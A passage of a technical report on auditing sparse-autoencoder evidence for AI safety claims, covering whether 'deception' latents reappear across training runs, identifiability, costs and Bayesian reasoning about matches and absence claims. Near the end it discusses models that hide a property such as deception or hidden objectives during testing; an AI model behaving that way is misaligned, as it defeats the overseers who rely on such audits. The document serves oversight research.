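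The reviewer should also ask whether the developer added targeted text to its dictionary's training data. If it did, a second dictionary trained on ordinary text may lack the latent even though the model represents the concept. If both training sets contain similar synthetic passages, the two dictionaries could match because both learned an artefact of those passages, so the reviewer should write or collect new passages.

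### The wrong number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off instead, in which more active latents improve reconstruction and fewer are easier to interpret.

Suppose, for example, that features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Half of the tokens that contain A also contain B, and the SAE may fire only one latent per token. If the latent for A points exactly along A, it misses B on the tokens that contain both, and the average squared error over all tokens containing A is 0.5. If it tilts 32° towards B, the average falls to 0.19, because the error drops more on tokens with both features than it rises on tokens with A alone. Training therefore favours a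 latent whose cosine with the true feature is only 0.85.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on synthetic data with five features, two of which were active on average. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. At 1.8, it mixed correlated features, even though they had started it from the correct solution. If two features rarely occurred together, each one's latent could take on a negative component of the other. For example, a "French poetry" latent might contain a small negative component of "Harry Potter".

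In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features, restricted to the same L0, had 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent.

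The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors in a dictionary:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |d_i \cdot d_j| .$$

The average similarity between latents rises when they absorb components of the same correlated features. On synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and single concepts were also easiest to predict from a few latents near that L0. Many open SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, because its curve can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. On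 Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

This mixing is a problem for a reviewer because it is systematic. It depends on which features occur together in the text, so two SAEs with different seeds and the same low L0 could mix the same features into a latent. The two latents would then match closely even though each is a blend. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o had 64 latents active per token. People outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether that is too low, but if it is, a second SAE with the same setting could reproduce the "toxic persona" latent with the same unwanted components.

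It would therefore be useful to train one dictionary at the developer's L0 and another at the L0 that the decoder cosines suggest. If the developer's latent has a match at its own L0 but several weaker counterparts at the suggested one, it is probably a blend. The cosine between matched latents may not reveal a mild blend. A latent with one unwanted component half as strong as the main one still has a cosine of 0.89 with the pure direction. With ten perpendicular components, each 0.4 times as strong as the main one, the cosine falls to 0.62 and the match fails.

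TopK dictionaries with more active latents agree less from seed to seed, so a failed match at a higher L0 needs its own comparison group. If the reviewer is unsure of the right L0, starting training with a high value and lowering it is safer than the reverse. In the synthetic experiment with a true L0 of 11, SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 still learned the correct features, while those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

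### What a second dictionary costs

Retraining takes little compute on an open model of modest size. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens in their 12-hour runs on Gemma 2 2B, so a reviewer with one A100 could run five seeds in less than three days. Matching the Gemma Scope SAEs would be more demanding, since each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole collection took more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations, although a reviewer would need only one layer.

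The arithmetic in training an SAE grows roughly with its width, the length of the activation vectors and the number of tokens. This gives a crude way to scale up the figure of 12 hours:

| Dictionary | Training tokens | Approximate time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 73,728 latents (reported) | 500 million | 12 hours |
| 770,000 latents | 500 million | 5 days |
| 34 million latents | 500 million | 8 months |
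| 2.1 million latents | 136 billion | 11 years |

The second row has enough latents for a concept that appears once in 500,000 tokens, assuming about a third of the latents are dead. The third row has the width of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but its token budget was chosen only for comparison. The last row has the width and token count of OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, and that run would take about four days with 1,000 processors.

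These estimates assume that the model has activation vectors as short as Gemma 2 2B's and is as cheap to run, so the cost for a frontier model would be higher. Newer processors and code that skips inactive latents would reduce the cost. The estimates are too rough for a budget, but they show that copying a frontier developer's dictionary costs thousands of times as much as the experiments that provide most of the evidence about reproducibility.

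A reviewer with limited compute who is checking a claim about a common concept should probably use that compute to train with several seeds and enough tokens. For a rare concept, a wider dictionary or targeted training text will help more than extra seeds.

### What access the check requires

The retraining studies used open models, so they had access to the activations. An ordinary interface to a closed model returns only text, so a reviewer of a closed frontier model depends on the developer for the activations needed to train a second dictionary.

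A developer could avoid sharing the weights by running the model on the reviewer's text and handing over the activation vectors from one layer. For 500 million tokens and vectors of 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B, the files would take up about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. With these files, the reviewer can train dictionaries, compare directions and measure when latents fire. Steering and ablation require running the rest of the model, so the developer would have to run those tests using vectors the reviewer sends back.

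The reviewer's check depends on who chooses the text as much as on who holds the files. If the developer supplies activations only from its own training text, the reviewer can change the seed, design and code but can't test whether the latent depends on the data. The reviewer also can't tell from the activations alone which snapshot of the model produced them.

Alternatively, the reviewer could run their own code on the developer's machines. The weights would stay there, and the reviewer could choose the text and carry out the ablations. If the developer is willing to provide the compute, the reviewer would not need their own. The reviewer would need to fix the seeds, thresholds and training length in advance and receive the results of every run. Otherwise, the developer could leave out runs in which its latent failed to appear.

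## Why equally good dictionaries differ, and methods that make them agree

Equally accurate dictionaries can differ because training selects only for low loss, and many dictionaries may have nearly the same loss. A problem is identifiable if everyone who solves it on the same data must get the same answer.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if any two independent training runs, given unlimited data, end with nearly the same decoder vectors and nearly the same latent activations for almost every token. Differences in the order or sign of the latents don't count. The definition doesn't refer to the model's true features, so researchers can test whether an SAE meets it by training twice and comparing the results.

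### Conditions for a unique answer

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which every vector is exactly a sum of at most k directions from an unknown dictionary. *Position*, the preprint of Song, Muhamed and colleagues' paper on consistency (2025), adapts a theorem about this version. The theorem assumes the spark condition, under which no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same vector. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples with k latents per example, they must be the same apart from the order and scaling of their directions.

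For a dictionary of m latents, the theorem's set contains

$$n = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 latents and three active, this is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, as in the main GPT-2 experiment on reappearance, it is about 10³⁶³. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 features and three active, Song and colleagues used only 50,000 examples, and their TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. But they had built this data to satisfy the theorem's other assumptions, and language-model activations probably violate several of them:

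| Condition for a unique answer | Why language-model activations may violate it |
|---|---|
| Each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions | SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained, and some concepts may need several dimensions |
| Latents that are active together have nearly perpendicular directions | Related concepts can overlap |
| Features occur in varied combinations | Some features never occur without another |
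| There is enough data | Many concepts are very rare |
| Training finds the best solution | The loss has many local minima, and a simple encoder may not find the best code |

Closely related concepts are likely to have overlapping directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reviews evidence that models tend to represent a category and its members in perpendicular directions, while the directions of members of the same category overlap. If "scams" and "broken promises" are both members of "deception", their directions may be so similar that different runs separate them differently.

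Hierarchies also violate the condition on combinations. In Nelson and colleagues' version, any latent must sometimes be the only one that two tokens have in common. A dictionary with correct latents for "lion" and "starts with L" can't satisfy this, because two tokens that share the "lion" latent always share the "starts with L" latent too. A dictionary with feature absorption might, because its "lion" latent fires without the "starts with L" latent. The theory could therefore guarantee that runs agree on the absorbed dictionary but not on the correct one.

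### One dictionary with several codes

Two runs that learn identical decoder vectors may still encode the same activation differently. Suppose a dictionary has a deception latent at (1, 0), a roleplay latent at (0, 1), and two blends of them at (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). A token with activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two latents, each at strength 1. It is also the sum of the two blends, each at strength 0.75. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the token exactly, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same reconstruction loss with either one.

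Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that gives equally accurate reconstructions but activates different latents on some tokens. Their construction allows negative activations, which ordinary SAEs don't have. In the example, a token of pure deception at (1, 0) would need a negative amount of the second blend, so an ordinary SAE could not represent it with the two blends. The ambiguity then affects only tokens on which the two concepts have similar strengths, but those are the important tokens for a "deceptive roleplay" claim.

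An L1 penalty would select the blends here, because the activations add up to about 1.5 with the blends and 2 with the pure latents. This may partly explain why SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more between seeds. But the penalty would select the blends even if the model represents deception and roleplay separately.

Nelson and colleagues' condition for excluding such ambiguity is based on the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing:

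$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2 .$$

Here z is a code, D is the matrix of decoder vectors, and δ is a small number. The latents must add up to a vector nearly as long as the code, so they can't largely cancel or reinforce each other. For two latents, the smallest possible δ is the absolute value of their cosine. It is 0.6 for the French and legal latents in the toy dictionary, and 1 for the French and source-code latents, which cancel completely.

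The classical property must hold for every possible combination of latents, which is infeasible to check. Nelson and colleagues' approximate version draws two tokens at random and requires the inequality only for codes built from the latents active on either token. Two tokens are necessary because ambiguity means that two different codes give the same vector. The difference between those codes would be a nonzero code that D turns into zero, which the inequality forbids when δ is below 1.

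They then prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy this condition, reconstruct almost every token accurately, and have latents that occur in varied combinations and strengths. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, while translating the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

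Real SAEs fall short of these conditions. On Pythia-160M, a TopK SAE had a squared error of 0.166 on activation vectors scaled to length 1, so the error was about a sixth of their squared length. Nelson and colleagues also measured how far sets of 80 strongly responding latents departed from the isometry property, where 0 is perfect. The TopK SAE scored 0.183, whereas random directions would score about 0.10. Its co-active latents therefore overlap more than random directions would, as expected if related concepts are active together.

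### Different axes for the same subspace

Two dictionaries can also cover the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose one has two perpendicular latents in a plane, and the other has the same two rotated by 45° within that plane. Each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, just above the usual threshold, although both dictionaries span the same plane.

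In four dimensions, one dictionary could use the four coordinate axes and the other these four vectors:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

The second dictionary's four vectors are perpendicular and span the same space as the coordinate axes, but each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis. At a threshold of 0.7, all eight latents would be orphans, with no match in the other dictionary.

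Sparsity normally helps choose between such sets of axes. If most tokens contain only one of the four original features, the first dictionary needs one latent per token and the second needs four. The choice becomes arbitrary when the activations fill the subspace evenly, or when the model represents more features there than the subspace has dimensions.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests the second case with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features have unrestricted directions, 20 lie in one shared plane, and each example combines eight of the 100. Latents for the 80 reappeared in almost every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, even though all 20 were real features of the data and the runs learned recognisably similar subspaces for them.

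It finds signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one dictionary effectively fill about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents. The main directions of one seed's unstable latents also describe other seeds' unstable latents well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from one seed's decoder vectors worked almost as well on another seed's, with an F1 score of around 0.7.

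This makes it less likely that unstable latents are just noise, but it helps little in judging a single named latent. A subspace of 450 dimensions out of 768 contains more than half of the squared length of a typical random direction, so a developer's latent could lie mostly inside it by chance. According to the paper, the synthetic model also shows only one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model has this cause.

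### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts may need a subspace instead of a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours. The activations formed smooth curves or surfaces, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

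Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle and the SAE has four latents in that plane, 90° apart. Each day lies on or between two neighbouring latents, which can reconstruct it exactly. This remains true if all four latents are rotated by the same angle, so training runs with different seeds may settle on different angles. In the worst case, each latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with its closest match in the other dictionary. With three evenly spaced latents, the worst case is 0.5. With seven it is 0.90, but each latent can still lie halfway between two latents of the other dictionary and match both equally well.

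Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two clean ways to represent such a concept. A small group of latents can span the whole subspace and fire together for every value, or each latent can cover one stretch of the curve, which they call tiling. They find that SAEs often mix the two, using many redundant latents that each respond to several parts of the curve. They suggest this explains some of the instability between runs, since several bases or tilings can represent the same shape equally well. It would also explain why steering with one latent often works poorly, because it moves the activation in a straight line and off the curve.

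Their examples are mostly quantities or cycles with a natural order. The model might also represent deception along several dimensions, such as its severity and the kind of false belief involved, but these experiments don't show that it does. A developer who wants to explain a failed match this way needs evidence that the concept has several dimensions.

### Testing a claim about a subspace

The developer might then claim that the model represents deception in a three-dimensional subspace, and that the position within it depends on the kind of deception. The developer would supply three perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, along with labelled examples of each kind. This claim is more precise than "the model has a deception feature", and a reviewer can test it with a second dictionary.

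The reviewer first picks a group of latents from that dictionary without looking at the developer's vectors. The reviewer can find the group with labelled examples of deception, for instance, or with Bhalla and colleagues' method, which fits a model borrowed from physics to find latents that fire together more or less often than expected. Latents that rarely fire together can still belong to one group, because latents that tile a curve tend to fire on different tokens. Searching for latents with similar directions may miss part of such a group.

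If U and V are matrices whose n columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, a simple measure of their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\,\|U^{\top}V\|_F^2 ,$$

the sum of all squared cosines between the columns of U and V, divided by n. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The two planes with axes 45° apart score 1. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of Gemma 2 2B's activation space would score about 0.001, though the reviewer should use a null with the same covariance as the activations here too.

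A high overlap doesn't show that the subspace represents deception. To test that, the reviewer can project new examples onto it and check whether their positions predict the kind of deception better than positions in random subspaces of the same size. For a causal test, the reviewer can move activations from the average for one kind towards the average for another, following the curve between them if there is one. If the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts, and equally long moves in other subspaces don't have that effect, the claim has strong support.

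The developer has to fix the number of dimensions before the test. Otherwise the developer could add dimensions after each failure until the subspace contained almost anything. A claim about a subspace is also less directly useful for monitoring, because the developer still needs a rule for which positions in the subspace should raise an alarm.

### Methods that make training runs agree

Nelson and colleagues try to remove three sources of disagreement. Their first change, which they take from earlier work, is AbsTopK. It keeps the k encoder outputs with the largest absolute values and allows negative activations, so that one latent can do the work of two opposite ones. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty for departing from the isometry property. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoder step with five steps that refine the code. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents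 on 512 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations:

| SAE | Squared error | Mean cosine of matched latents | Overlap of active latents (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

AbsTopK alone gave the most agreement, and adding the isometry penalty reduced it. The iSAE-ME version had the lowest error but agreed less than plain TopK on both directions and active latents. The strengths in its codes did differ less. On synthetic data with independent random features, iSAE-ME raised the overlap of active latents from 0.113 to 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations.

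In AbsTopK and iSAE dictionaries, a decoder vector and its opposite can play the same role, so it makes sense to ignore the sign of the cosine when comparing two latents of this kind. When comparing such a latent with one from a developer's ordinary dictionary, the reviewer should check whether the AbsTopK or iSAE latent fires positively or negatively on the claimed concept.

*Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) removes the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, finds each token's code by solving an optimisation problem with the current dictionary. It then recalculates the strengths of the selected latents without the sparsity penalty and updates the dictionary. It also penalises latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

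Across two language and two image models, ConSDL reached an average cosine of 0.84 between matched latents and a correlation of 0.78 between their activations. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six other designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of them on each measure. ConSDL therefore improves agreement on when latents fire more than agreement on their directions. It takes more compute, and the tests used only small models.

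ConSDL may not make it easier to find a latent from a developer's ordinary SAE, because it tends to learn more specific latents. In Pythia-160M, a "baseball" latent from a ReLU SAE corresponded to several ConSDL latents for team names, pitching and field positions. A reviewer's ConSDL runs could match each other closely but contain no single match for the developer's latent.

A much simpler change is to penalise large weights during training. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, this raised the share of live latents that passed the strict encoder-decoder rule from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70M. But around 90% of the latents died. In the dictionaries used for steering, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary,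 but they didn't compare their results with an ordinary SAE of that size.

The same penalty raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0% among latents that received a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents received one without the penalty, but only 185 did with the penalty. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8%.

Archetypal SAEs look less promising, since their runs agreed less than those of ordinary TopK SAEs once Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also reports trying them on language-model activations without getting competitive reconstructions.

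They had more success with pooling. They combined the latents from several GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its score for interpretable explanations rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its results on two tests of targeted edits got slightly worse. The brief training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still improve reconstruction.

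Pooling finds the latents that reappear across runs, but it adds no further independent check of them. If the developer's latent is in the pool because it appeared in nine of ten runs, those nine runs are the evidence for it. Two pooled dictionaries built from the same runs would agree almost automatically. A pool could also exclude a real but rare feature that most runs miss.

### From agreement to truth

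Agreement can come from the method alone, as it does with shared starting weights. An L1 penalty could also lead every run to learn the same blend, and a design could lead every run to the same kind of absorption. Using different seeds doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share.

The ablations in *Beyond SAEs* come close to demonstrating this. On the image model CLIP, a version of ConSDL without its last two components had a mean cosine of 0.84 between runs, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But only 25% of its latents were usable, mainly because 9,270 were near-duplicates, whereas almost all latents in the full version were usable. Someone choosing between the two by agreement alone would have picked the worse version. This shows that runs can agree on a poor dictionary, which isn't quite the same as agreeing on false features.

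In synthetic tests, where the true features are known, dictionaries that agree more usually recover those features better. Across the data settings and SAE designs in *Beyond SAEs*, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. However, the data in these tests are sparse sums of fixed directions, as the methods assume, so the tests can't show whether agreement is equally informative when a model's activations have some other structure.

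Low agreement between runs can also be misleading, because the runs may still have found the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with only 80 true features. The true features matched their counterparts among the latents with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77. They attribute this to the spare latents, which allow several good solutions. Part of the gap also arises because the first average covers the best 80 latents and the second covers all 160. If 80 latents match at 0.95 and the other 80 at 0.59, the overall average is 0.77.

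For a single feature, the agreement between two dictionaries limits how accurate both can be. If two latents each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true direction, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.80. If it is lower, at least one of them has a cosine below 0.95 with the true direction. High agreement doesn't show that either is accurate, because two latents can be identical and both wrong. The argument assumes that each dictionary represents the feature with a single latent.

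Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for using SAEs to uncover a model's true mechanisms, since two different mechanisms can't both be correct. Song and colleagues add that consistent latents save researchers from relabelling every new dictionary, and that safety claims need a measured level of stability. This reasoning is persuasive for the claim that a model has one particular deception direction, but less so for two sets of axes in the same plane, because both can describe the plane correctly.

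Requiring latents to appear in every run would also exclude many rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest. A developer's report that followed this rule would be more reproducible but could omit an uncommon and dangerous behaviour.

The alternative is to treat a dictionary as a useful decomposition without claiming that its latents are the model's own units. Song and colleagues attribute this view to Paulo and Belrose. This view is enough for some safety uses. For example, a developer can claim that a latent detects 90% of persona jailbreaks at a given rate of false alarms, and the reviewer can check this on new prompts whether or not the latent reappears in a second dictionary. But a developer who takes this view can't cite the dictionary as evidence that the model has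 no deception feature, because a useful decomposition need not include everything the model represents.

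## What a match or a failed match shows

Searching a second dictionary for the developer's latent is a diagnostic test. Its result is informative only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, or the other way round. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask the same of evidence in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or reliable. One measure they discuss is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

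$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})} .$$

The odds on the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the reviewer has learned nothing about whether the claim is true.

### Accidents and artefacts

If the model doesn't have the feature, the developer's latent could be an accident of one training run, which few other runs would repeat, or an artefact that the method or the data produces every time. For example, an L0 that is too low can blend the same correlated features in every run.

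A match is strong evidence that the latent is not an accident, because an accidental latent should rarely appear in both dictionaries. But a match hardly helps rule out an artefact, since artefacts reappear as reliably as real features do.

### A worked example

Suppose 70% of real features reappear in a new dictionary with probability 0.95, and the other 30% with probability 0.05. Suppose accidents also reappear with probability 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the pattern in the reappearance data, where most latents reappear in nearly every run or in almost none.

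A real feature then has a match with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so the likelihood ratio for a match is 0.68/0.05, or about 14. For a failure it is 0.32/0.95, or 0.34. The table shows what happens over several runs, starting from even odds between a real feature and an accident:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the feature is real |
|---|---|---|
| One match | 13.6 | 93% |
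| Two matches | 253 | 99.6% |
| One failure | 0.34 | 25% |
| Two failures | 0.30 | 23% |
| Twenty failures | 0.30 | 23% |

Twenty failures are barely stronger evidence than one. If the reviewer treated them as independent and multiplied 0.34 by itself twenty times, the ratio would be about one in 3 billion. But the runs aren't independent, because they all test the same latent. The correct ratio for n failures is

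$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05^n + 0.3 \times 0.95^n}{0.95^n} \approx 0.3 .$$

The first failure nearly rules out a stable real feature. The remaining possibilities are an unstable real feature and an accident. Both fail to match 95% of the time, so further failures don't help distinguish them. Each further match is more evidence of a stable feature, because a stable feature matches almost every time, while an accident would need a new coincidence in each run. Training with extra seeds is therefore a good way to confirm that a latent is stable, but not to show that the model lacks the feature.

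The limit of 0.30 is the assumed share of real features that reappear as rarely as accidents do, and nobody knows that share for a language model. In the synthetic experiment from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, real features crowded into one plane still reappeared about 25% of the time. If unstable real features in a language model did the same, twenty failures would give a ratio of about 0.003, which is close to a refutation. It isn't clear how many of the unstable GPT-2 latents in that study represent real features.

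The ratio for a match depends mostly on how often accidental latents match. If they matched 1% of the time, the ratio would be 68. In a crowded region where they matched 20% of the time, it would be only 3.4. The example also leaves out latents with intermediate probabilities of matching, which were common on GPT-2. Three matches in five runs would be unlikely for any kind of latent in the example and would suggest an intermediate probability.

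Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting numbers on such probabilities, but they find "what if" calculations useful. This one mainly shows which quantities a reviewer needs to estimate.

### Why repeated matches reach a ceiling

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the feature is real, a 40% chance that it is an accident and a 10% chance that it is an artefact. Artefacts reappear with probability 0.95, and the other numbers stay the same:

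| Result | Real feature | Accident | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| One match | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Five matches | 78% | Almost 0% | 22% |
| One failure | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Twenty failures | 27% | 73% | Almost 0% |

After five matches, an accident is practically impossible, but the probability of an artefact is 22%, more than twice what it was before the check. More seeds wouldn't lower it. This is a problem if a safety case depends on the claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through part of an argument with seven components and found that each needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

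To get past the ceiling, the reviewer has to change something other than the seed. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence E₂ adds to a claim C after a first piece E₁:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_2, E_1)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)} .$$

The gain in confidence is largest when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if the claim is also true. In the example, a second match is unsurprising when only the seed changes, because its probability is 0.93 if the feature is real and 0.90 overall. Confidence therefore rises only from 75% to 78%.

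Suppose the reviewer also changes the training text, and that a feature that has matched once matches again with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.1 if it is an artefact of the developer's text. A second match then raises confidence that the feature is real from 75% to about 95%, while a failed match lowers it only to about 57%. Changing the text helps detect only artefacts that depend on the text. A blend caused by a low L0 could still appear with the new text, so the reviewer would have to change the L0 too.

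Matching across different texts is a strict test, but matches are not rare. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares dictionaries trained on five kinds of text, using two embedding models. Each pair of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of its latents. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually produced no matching directions and never more than 15%.

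### Claims about existence, meaning, activity and causation

Of the five kinds of claim, retraining provides the most evidence about existence claims, which the calculations above cover. It provides much less evidence about claims of meaning. The latent reappears whether its label is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1.

Matches in several dictionaries can still show which part of a latent's meaning is stable across training runs. Suppose five dictionaries each have a counterpart of the "deception" latent. All five counterparts fire on scams, but only two fire on harmless roleplay. Firing on roleplay is then probably a peculiarity of some runs, and the reviewer can suggest a narrower label.

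For claims about activity, a second dictionary is most useful when the developer says a feature was inactive. The developer's latent may not have fired because a more specific latent absorbed that case. A second dictionary may divide the cases differently, so if its matching latent fires on the same transcript, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the claim. If neither latent fires, that is weaker evidence, because more specific latents could have absorbed the case in both dictionaries.

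To test a claim about causation, the reviewer can use matches to find which part of the developer's vector produces the effect. The reviewer averages the matched decoder vectors from several runs and splits the developer's vector into a component along that average and a remainder. Steering the model with each part, scaled to the same length, shows whether the effect comes from what the runs share or from something specific to the developer's run. If only the remainder changes the model's behaviour, the steering result doesn't support the claim about the shared feature. If the shared part changes it, the effect could still come from a blend of features that every run learns.

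### Absence claims

Training a second dictionary can refute a claim that a feature is absent, but it can do little to confirm one. Suppose a developer says its model has no deception feature, and the reviewer's dictionary contains a latent that fires on deceptive passages, does not fire on similar passages that aren't deceptive, and changes the model's behaviour when the reviewer steers with it. That latent is strong evidence against the claim. The developer could reply that it is an accident of one training run, but training more dictionaries with different random seeds is a good way to test that.

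Because the search covers so many latents, one can appear to detect deception by chance. With 100 deceptive and 100 honest passages, the best of 65,536 latents would have an AUROC of about 0.68 even if every latent's activations were random noise. On new passages, its AUROC would be about 0.5. The reviewer should therefore choose the candidate on one set of passages and test it on another.

The reviewer also has to address the claim the developer actually made. Anthropic's absence claim for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, covers only features that changed during training. To refute it, the reviewer would need to run the second dictionary on both snapshots and find a deception latent whose activity had clearly risen.

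A second search that finds nothing adds little evidence that a feature is absent, because both searches may miss the same features. In synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, feature recovery could depend heavily on the SAE design. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three, by a cosine threshold of 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance. Two BatchTopK dictionaries trained on such data could both miss nearly every real feature.

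Two dictionaries of similar width trained on similar text can also miss the same rare features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that, under certain assumptions, wider dictionaries recover more features in order of how common they are in the training text. One assumption is that each activation is exactly a sparse sum of fixed features, which may not hold for real models. But the paper's experiments fit the prediction fairly well. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches at all five larger widths, up to about 131,000.

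As another illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a deception feature. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the feature is common enough for each dictionary to find it with probability 0.9, and a 70% chance that it is so rare that each finds it with probability 0.02. If one dictionary fails to find the feature, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to 42%. After two failures it is 40%, and after ten it is still 36%.

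Searching at several widths, or on text where the concept is more common, should therefore help more than repeating the same search. In some cases in the same experiments on embedding models, even a general feature disappeared at medium widths and returned in wider dictionaries. A reviewer who searched only at a medium width could therefore conclude that a broad deception feature was absent when a wider dictionary would have contained it.

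A failed search is much stronger evidence that a feature is absent if the reviewer can show that the search would probably have found it. If the same search finds 95% of comparable features that are known to be present, a failure lowers the probability that the feature exists from 50% to about 5%. It is hard to decide which features are comparable, because nobody knows how common or how strong an undiscovered deception feature would be. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty and dataset as possible reasons for missing a variable that the model has, and argues that negative results are most informative when researchers state the search procedure and evaluation metrics precisely.

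The developer can usually defend a limited claim, such as "we found no deception latent in a search that found 57 of 60 control concepts, each appearing about once in 100,000 tokens". The claim that the model has no deception feature goes well beyond that evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe a similar problem with tests of behaviour. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. They argue that claims about the absence of deception or hidden objectives need evidence from inside the model, but that interpretability isn't mature enough to provide it alone. Dictionary searches show why, since they can't distinguish a model without a deception feature from one whose deception feature is missing from both dictionaries.

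### What would refute an existence claim

Barrett and colleagues distinguish several kinds of doubt about a safety argument. A rebutting doubt is based on evidence that the claim is false, while an undercutting doubt is about whether the evidence supports the claim. An ordinary failed match mostly raises an undercutting doubt. It makes one latent in one dictionary look like weaker evidence that the model has the feature, but does little to show that the model lacks it.

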